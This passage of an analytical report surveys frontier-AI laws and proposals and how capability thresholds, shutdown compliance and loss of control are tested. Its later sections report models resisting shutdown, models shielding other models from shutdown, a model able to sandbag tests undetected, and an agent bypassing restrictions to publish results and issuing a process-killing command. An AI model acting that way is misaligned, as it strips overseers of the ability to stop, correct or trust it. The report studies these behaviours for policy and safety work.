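The definition doesn't mention irreversibility. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment would qualify even if insurers replaced all of it within a month. The permanent loss of a hospital's imaging archive would fall far short. With fixed figures, regulators at least don't have to argue about what "irreversible" means.

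The list of routes to harm excludes a lot. Suppose the hospital agent mistakes the live archive for a duplicate, deletes it as part of its normal work, and stops when an engineer tells it to. Even if 60 patients died as a result, the accident would be hard to fit under any of the three headings, because the agent didn't make a weapon, attack anyone or escape control.

SB 53 treats loss of control as a way of causing harm, not as a harm in itself, so an escape matters only if it creates a foreseeable risk of 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. A one-in-ten chance of such an incident is surely "material", but a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about one in 100,000.

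The outcome definition determines what developers must look for. A large developer must publish a framework with thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use, normally every three months, according to text quoted on *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES. This duty matters because a model can be dangerous inside a company long before any customer uses it.

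Developers must also report critical safety incidents. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, they have 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes a death or an injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is reportable even if no one is hurt, provided that the model does it outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

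The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) allows the state to fine developers that break these rules but not to stop a model. According to its findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risks and require additional legislation.

In June 2025, New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, a bill stricter than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", set at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban and adopted California's figures, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect in January 2027.

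### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill used nearly the same definition of danger as SB 53, but used it to limit when the government could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could do so only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

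The Commerce Department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for the order. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Critics objected mostly to how hard this would be. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. Hashim also criticized letting the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie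 Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied a few days later in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared this to how officials handle urgent chemical or workplace hazards. He also said the risk threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it.

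California's SB 53 gives the 50-casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft less support than it seems to, because the two use the figure for different purposes. SB 53 uses it to determine which risks a company must assess and report, while the draft would use it to determine when the government may stop a model. A high figure does limited harm in SB 53, because companies can still study smaller risks voluntarily. In the draft, it would prevent officials from using this power against a model that threatened 40 lives.

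Mowshowitz's main objection is that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He argues that regulators can weigh costs against benefits for ordinary workplace dangers, but that with frontier AI the government should stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that even under American workplace law, a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

Suppose a 45-day halt costs a developer and its users $2 billion, and failing to halt a dangerous model would do $200 billion of permanent damage. Halting a model is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 percent. A judge who wanted proof that disaster was more likely than not would refuse far too often. But a government that acted at 1 percent would halt 99 harmless models for every dangerous one, and a company might fear that an official with a grudge could always find some reason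 to suspect it. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft as a company already targeted by a capricious administration.

The word "imminent" causes a separate problem. Anthropic's safety policy defines only one danger by irreversibility, which is that AI systems could secretly sabotage a company's work and so irreversibly raise the odds of a catastrophe years later. If a judge took "imminent" to mean that the deaths themselves must be near, the draft would not let Commerce block a model that posed this danger.

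### How the FRONTIER Act differs

The critics preferred the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It copies most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures and the reference to evading control, and also counts help with cyber weapons. The two federal proposals have such similar definitions that most of the disagreement is about who has to prove what, and when.

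Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model without going to court first. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order that lasts up to 45 days and a final order that lasts up to 90 days, which the Secretary may renew only after making a new finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. It can then demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and afterwards go to court. These limits address part of Anthropic's worry about abuse, because a bad order would expire by itself.

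The bill also makes "imminent" easier to satisfy by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which allows for the deaths to come later. On that reading, the Secretary could act against a model that had already sabotaged its successor, although somebody would still have to show that a single future incident might kill more than 50 people.

The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control and the theft of a model's weights reportable incidents even if nobody is hurt. This would provide clearly better early warning than SB 53, since a regulator would hear about a harmless escape before a harmful one. But the bill's definitions don't explain what loss of control is, so it is unclear whether a brief lapse would count.

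Independent verifiers must apply a less satisfactory test to the very largest developers. They have to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This test omits the value of waiting, which an irreversible decision gives up. In the earlier example of an AI agent that eleven hospitals could install irreversibly, the agent would pass because the expected benefits were 19 units and the expected loss was 12, even though waiting a year for better information was the better choice.

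A smaller flaw is that regulators could raise the compute threshold above 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

Anthropic's draft does some things better. Hashim credits it with good rules on company security and provisions for containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic has also moved towards its critics. On 7 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the draft would have overridden too much state law, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He promised to support compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', and waiting periods to slow AI systems' self-improvement. He also wants regulation that can delay or prevent a release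 that poses a major safety risk.

The FRONTIER Act would override SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law on transparency, audits and incident reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to TechSpot, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI outright, with 20-year prison sentences for developers who ignored the rules. This is purely a capability threshold, so no one would have to estimate casualties to apply it, but courts would need a definition of superintelligence.

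### California's emergency powers

On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of an AI model in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, which revives the central idea of the bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

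A further power would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the announcement describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Because the rule targets an activity, a regulator would only have to show that humans weren't involved, not that the successor was especially capable or could kill 51 people. The activity is treated separately because of the risk of losing control, as the announcement warns that, unchecked, it could leave people unable to see or steer what happens next.

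The published list of proposals doesn't define an emergency. If legislators borrow SB 53's definition, the state would have to wait for a risk of mass casualties, and a model that had escaped but seemed harmless might not qualify. If they use a broader definition, companies will object that it could be abused, as Anthropic did in Washington. Legislators may have to choose soon. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

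Congress could override these state measures. The FRONTIER Act would probably block California's testing requirement, since the Act would bar new state rules on auditing and verification. A state shutdown power might survive, because the Act's summary doesn't list it among the things states could no longer regulate. Anthropic's October draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

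| Law or proposal | Who or what it covers | What counts as danger | Role of irreversibility or control | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; listed high-risk uses | Risks specific to high-impact capabilities; harm to health, safety or rights | Reversibility is a factor in listing uses and part of one kind of serious incident | The Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
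| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above compute and cost limits | Mass casualties or comparable harm | Developer must be able to shut down the copies it controls | Courts could order a halt |
| SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Evading control is one route to harm | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | None |
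| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | The same figures, if the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Evading control is one route to harm | A federal court, on Commerce's petition |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | The same figures | Evading control is one route to harm; loss of control is reportable by itself | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| California's recommendations | All AI developers for baseline standards | Emergencies, not yet defined | Verified shutdown procedures; a cap on self-improvement | The state, immediately |

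### Red lines between countries

International proposals tend to be shorter and stricter, because their authors want governments to forbid some things altogether. The best-known early list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell agreed on five red lines. They are often described as forbidden behaviours, but only one is clearly written that way:

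| Beijing red line | What it forbids, in short | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Being *able* to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | A capability |
| Power-seeking | *Taking actions* that unduly increase its power and influence | A behaviour |
| Weapons | Substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | An effect on what people can do |
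| Cyberattacks | Being *able* to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | A capability, described by its effect |
| Deception | Being *able* to consistently mislead designers or regulators about the other four | A capability |

An AI system that can copy itself would violate the line on replication even if it never has, but one that could seize power would violate the line on power-seeking only if it tried. The word "able" in the replication line is ambiguous. Copying a large file to another computer takes little skill, so a ban based on skill would cover nearly every good coding agent. If "able" refers to what a system can do in its actual surroundings, a developer could comply by keeping the model's weights where the model can't reach them. The second meaning is much more practical, but a regulator would have to inspect the whole installation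 as well as the model.

None of the five lines requires irreversible harm. A cyberattack that cost a bank a large sum would cross one of them even if the bank later recovered all of it. The hospital agent's mistaken deletion would not cross any.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The call left the choice of lines to governments, but its organisers offered examples. Some forbid uses, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance, and others concern the systems themselves, such as those that can replicate without permission.

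One of the organisers' examples, the "termination principle", would forbid developing any AI system that people can't immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of it. The test is therefore control, regardless of what the system can do or whether it has harmed anyone. Developers could show that they comply by running drills, as under SB 1047, but the principle is stricter because it also covers copies the developer doesn't control. Taken literally, it could rule out publishing the weights of any model.

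By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The end of that year would fall almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. A call for a framework is also less specific than a red line, because governments could accept it before deciding whether to forbid a capability, a behaviour or an effect.

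## How well can a capability threshold be measured?

Most company policies and several laws require action once a model can do something dangerous, so they work only if testers can find out what a model can do. Testers can now measure hacking ability fairly well, but their results for biological weapons are much harder to interpret, mainly because testers can't safely try the dangerous task.

### From a threat to a verdict

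A company starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a harm and how. When OpenAI tested Astra for help with biological weapons, one threat it considered was a novice trying to make a known pathogen. It then judged that such a person would most likely fail for lack of laboratory skill, particularly tacit knowledge, which experienced biologists have but seldom write down.

Testers can't ask novices to make a pathogen, so they use proxy tests, safer tasks that a model should find difficult if it lacks the dangerous ability. Before running them, OpenAI decides what score on each would suggest that a model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four such tests for this threat, with target scores based on how well human experts did:

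| Test | Target score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on failed virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

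OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous questions, so the model may score low because it refuses to answer, not because it can't. The last column adjusts for this, which changes the result on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, short of the 48 it needed, and passed only because OpenAI gave it credit for 16 that it had declined to answer fully.

Testers also try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They vary the prompts, connect the model to tools and switch off the filters that ordinary users face. For some tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual refusals. Experts then probe the model by hand, a practice called red-teaming, and outside organisations run their own tests.

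Finally, people at the company decide how to classify the model, because no formula converts the scores into a classification. OpenAI calls this decision a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In biology, Astra beat the target on three of four tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative. It still treated the model as High as a precaution, and noted that laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

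A company that dislikes the consequences of crossing a threshold can take advantage of this last step. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one justification for Anthropic's change of policy in February was that it had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since crossing one could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if a company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might require it to pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed.

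### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model may fail a task it is capable of only because it lacked a good prompt, a useful tool or enough time. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a lower bound on capability. Users will keep inventing better prompts and tools after a model's release, so the model may later do things it never did in testing.

Time alone can change the result of a capability test, as one of OpenAI's hacking tests shows. The company's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser. They gave it the source code and standard research tools but no hints, and let it direct up to 64 helper agents. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. If the experts had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure, even though the model was just as capable. They then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they told Astra to adapt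 its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

Failing a test is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, so OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. A model might also fail on purpose, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can do so undetected when testers instruct it to.

However, a model may be good at a test and much worse at the ability it is meant to measure, so a lower bound on its score is not a lower bound on danger. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated, because Astra could have read about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI built a second version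 of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

### The zone of ambiguity

Easy tests are useful while models fail them. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, so a low score is good evidence of safety. But answering questions is only a small part of that task, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, and the company calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

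Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It applied the stricter safeguards anyway. But thresholds were also supposed to persuade other companies and governments to act, and a company can't argue for that very well if it isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous.

A better test would measure what people can do with a model's help. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of this kind, probably the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), where Hong, Kleinman and colleagues thank several Anthropic staff for help with the design. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic,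 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

The participants received no biology lessons and no procedure, so they had to work out for themselves how to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. These are the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks separate so that the results could not be combined into anything dangerous.

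Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Sixty-nine percent of AI users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users also got further through nearly every stage of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

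A METR (2026) post by one of the trial's co-authors notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on a quick test of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's AI group could use o3, but its members rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But the trial doesn't establish that the models were harmless. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph of their work, and many participants used the models badly. A determined attacker might learn to use them better. However, the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

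Even a clear result would have to be converted into an estimate of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. By that standard, the trial is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025.

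The trial is much less informative about current models. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. METR's post puts the cost at $1.9 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, and identifies a shortage of skilled staff as the main constraint. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still a good guide.

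Whether people can wait for good evidence about a model's capability depends partly on whether the company can reverse the release, and capability thresholds don't take this into account. Suppose a trial finds in August that a model released in March is dangerous. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards that day, after five months of extra risk, but it can't do this if it has published the weights.

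### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first suspected in early August 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking, and was sure by 1 September. One way for a model to reach the threshold is to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The strongest evidence came from the expert-led tests. Besides breaking the browser, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to take full control of the machine within 12 hours. In tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successful attacks affected browsers, phones and cloud databases.

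Irregular saw no successful attack on a *fully* hardened target, though, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could object that a browser and an operating system are not "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's decision was still reasonable, because Irregular's tests give only a lower bound on what Astra can do, and wrongly calling it Critical would do far less harm than wrongly calling it safe.

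OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems. In August, OpenAI had said that tighter security for training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

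The company could reach a conclusion in under four weeks because its test closely matched the dangerous activity. Breaking into a real browser in a laboratory takes the same skill as breaking into one on somebody's computer, and the only difference is that the testers report the flaw instead of exploiting it. Biologists have no equivalent test, because a real pathogen is dangerous wherever somebody makes it.

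### What makes a good tripwire?

In 2024, Karnofsky proposed five criteria for choosing capability thresholds, which he calls "tripwires". One is that a tripwire's description should help people design a "limit eval", the hardest test of an ability that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes a limit eval, no other practical test could show that it lacks the ability, so its developer should assume that it probably has it. If a model fails an easier test that any dangerous model would pass, the developer can skip the limit eval.

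| Criterion | Helping novices make biological weapons | Astra's Critical threshold for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible route to harm | Met: the model replaces an expert adviser | Met: attackers could exploit flaws faster than defenders repair them |
| Safeguards that are hard to put in place | Met: reliable refusals and theft-proof weights | Met, judging by OpenAI's costs and delays |
| Very high potential damage | Trillions of dollars, going by Covid-19 | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year, which Karnofsky considered a weaker case |
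| A guide to designing limit evals | Partly met: laboratory trials can copy the steps but not the whole process | Mostly met, though "many" and "hardened" are vague |
| Might arrive fairly soon | Possibly, but the evidence is ambiguous | Arrived in less than two years |

The criterion about difficult safeguards is easy to overlook. If a precaution takes little time and money, such as keeping a hospital's backups out of an AI agent's reach, people should take it as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible, without waiting for a threshold.

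Biological weapons could do more damage than hacking, but the ability to hack is easier to measure. This complicates regulation based mainly on capability, because the abilities that could do the most harm may also be the most dangerous to test.

### Is capability worth measuring?

The best argument for capability thresholds is that people can apply them before anyone is hurt. Astra broke into its browser under supervision, and the browser's developers received a report and a proposed fix. If OpenAI had waited for a harmful outcome, the first evidence of the same ability might have been an attack on a bank.

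Outsiders can also repeat the tests. The non-profit SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, ran its own test on an early version of Astra, which scored 57.8 percent, between OpenAI's two figures. Outside checks are limited because OpenAI controls who gets early access and is withholding the names of the products Astra broke into until their makers can repair them. But a forecast of how many people a model might kill would be much harder to check.

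A developer can also publish a capability threshold before it knows which of its models will cross it. OpenAI published its definition of Critical hacking ability 16 months before applying it to Astra. If it had written the definition in August 2026, with a valuable model waiting, it would have been tempted to set the threshold just above what Astra could do.

The main objection is that capability thresholds don't account for who has access to a model, what safeguards surround it or what it tends to do. Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a capability threshold ranks it as more dangerous. But in OpenAI's tests, Sol attacked decoy targets more than half the time and Astra never did. Karnofsky argues that danger also depends on society's defences. If every company that sells synthetic DNA checked its orders properly, a model that knew how to build a virus would be less dangerous,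 even though the model itself hadn't changed.

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that capability gives a worst case, which a regulator needs to know because safeguards can fail. Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have roughly an even chance of getting through at least once in eight tries. OpenAI has other safeguards behind this one, but someone who doubts them can reasonably plan for the possibility that they all fail.

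This reply is convincing for weapons and hacking, where the harm requires a rare ability, but not for the hospital agent that erases an archive, where a low capability score doesn't limit the damage.

The reply also conflicts with treating test results as a lower bound. If testers see only part of what a model can do, they see only part of the worst case, so a company has to act while test results are still some distance below the level it considers dangerous. OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins" when it compares models with its risk tiers, but doesn't say how large they are.

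## Can irreversible harm or loss of control be assessed before deployment?

Testers can look for a capability before deployment because the model already has it, but they can't examine an outcome that hasn't happened yet. When the hospitals decide whether to install their agent, it has erased nothing, and it may never do so. Waiting for a loss would answer the question too late, and causing one on purpose would do the harm they want to prevent.

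To apply an outcome criterion in advance, people therefore have to test stand-ins, which are things they can observe now that make the outcome more or less likely. They can order a model to stop and see whether it does, or count its mistakes over many trial runs. They can also check what surrounds the model, including its permissions, the backups and the off switch. The shutdown test is one of the hardest stand-ins to interpret, even though it sounds closest to loss of control.

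### Ordering a busy model to stop

The best-known shutdown test comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment so far. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that its next request would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

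OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt the work.

When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2 percent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 percent when the researchers made it clear that it should shut down even with its task unfinished. It fell to 2 percent when they wrote that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

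Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The company's researchers built a similar test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model accepted the shutdown at once.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
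|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message might come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means that a newer model will replace it for good | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after finishing the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted most when it faced permanent replacement, and should also have objected to shutdown after finishing its work. The researchers concluded that the models had received two conflicting orders without a clear priority between them. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning cited a need to complete the task or at least save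 its progress.

Gemini's reasoning also showed doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This doubt appeared in a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply without an advance warning. With the warning, Gemini failed much less often, but the doubt appeared in 89 percent of the failures. The test may therefore have partly measured how a model approaches a strange puzzle.

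Palisade didn't accept that this settled the matter. Its researchers had listed unclear instructions and survival behaviour as possible causes, but they said these "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own set-up and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's. They took this as more evidence that small changes in wording affect the result too much for the test to reveal a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild one.

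One commenter thought the post missed the point and argued that a model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task is doing exactly what the theory of the off switch predicts. On this view, a clear instruction can override that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut that a cleverer model might find. One of the researchers replied that the experiment showed models reasoning about their particular task, which isn't evidence of a general tendency to preserve themselves.

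### Does the motive matter?

For a regulator who wants to know whether people can stop a system, how often it fails to stop matters more than why. If the hospital agent keeps deleting files after an engineer has told it to stop, the scans are lost whether it was acting to preserve itself or had misread its instructions. Conflicting instructions are also common in real workplaces. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, while the public benchmark it was working on told participants to post theirs on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the benchmark's rules and got past restrictions meant to keep it offline. The disclosure did little harm, but nobody could undo it. Although OpenAI soon closed the post, other people had already seen the method and used it in their own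 entries.

The motive matters when deciding how to respond to resistance. If a model resists because it is confused, developers can easily write clearer instructions and test them. A model that valued its own survival might comply whenever it expected to be caught, so a good test result would be much weaker evidence that the problem was fixed.

Thorstad gives four reasons for not reading Palisade's results as evidence that people will be unable to stop a catastrophic AI system. The task was harmless, it was a single study of a single task, one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance, and clearer instructions removed the resistance. These are mostly good reasons, but the one about a single model applies only to runs with an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. Because the task was harmless, the results also don't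 show whether a model would resist more or less when the stakes are higher. It might be more willing to stop if it understood that carrying on would kill people, or less willing if its task seemed more important than a few maths problems. Testers can only simulate such a situation, because creating a real one would be irresponsible.

The dispute widened in 2026, when researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported that some models act to protect *other* models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with a Google DeepMind team's work on self-preservation. That team had found that sabotage almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of achieving a goal, and that businesses almost never write prompts that do. Dawn Song, one of the California researchers, replied that her team's prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal either.

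The Californian team doesn't know why this happens. A later Fortune article (2026) mentions two possible explanations: the models may be imitating the way people protect each other in human writing, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither involves a model's own survival, so a test that only tries to shut down the model being tested could miss the behaviour. Hospitals that run several agents should also test what the others do when an engineer shuts one down.

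Shutdown tests take little time to attempt. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a project in which one participant set out to rebuild Palisade's experiment within a week. Outsiders could therefore check a developer's results if they had access to the model and the exact instructions.

### What three hundred clean tests show

If a model passes all n independent test runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the model fails each run with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true failure rate were any higher, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

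| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Google DeepMind's 1,000 perfect runs with Gemini are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, and the 500 perfect runs with each OpenAI model are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 percent. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a larger sample might have turned up a few failures. The true rate may also be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate the tests can't exclude. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

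Testing for rare disasters quickly becomes impractical. To show that an agent destroys something irreplaceable in fewer than one in a million deletions, the hospitals would need about three million deletions without a loss, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 a night. With enough simulated hospitals, they could run three million in a few days, but the results would establish the loss rate only in simulation.

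The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the scenario largely determines whether the model fails, the developer has effectively run about 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent. Gemini's compliance rose from 7 to 100 percent when its instructions changed, so thousands of runs with one set of instructions are weak evidence of how a model will behave with another.

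OpenAI's existing tests failed to capture unwanted actions by the model that posted its results in public. The model, built to work alone for very long periods, took these actions while in use by a limited group of staff. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small number of the cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and it judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. Judged by its outcome, the command was harmless, but the outcome might have been different on a slightly faster machine.

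### When a model can tell that it is in a test

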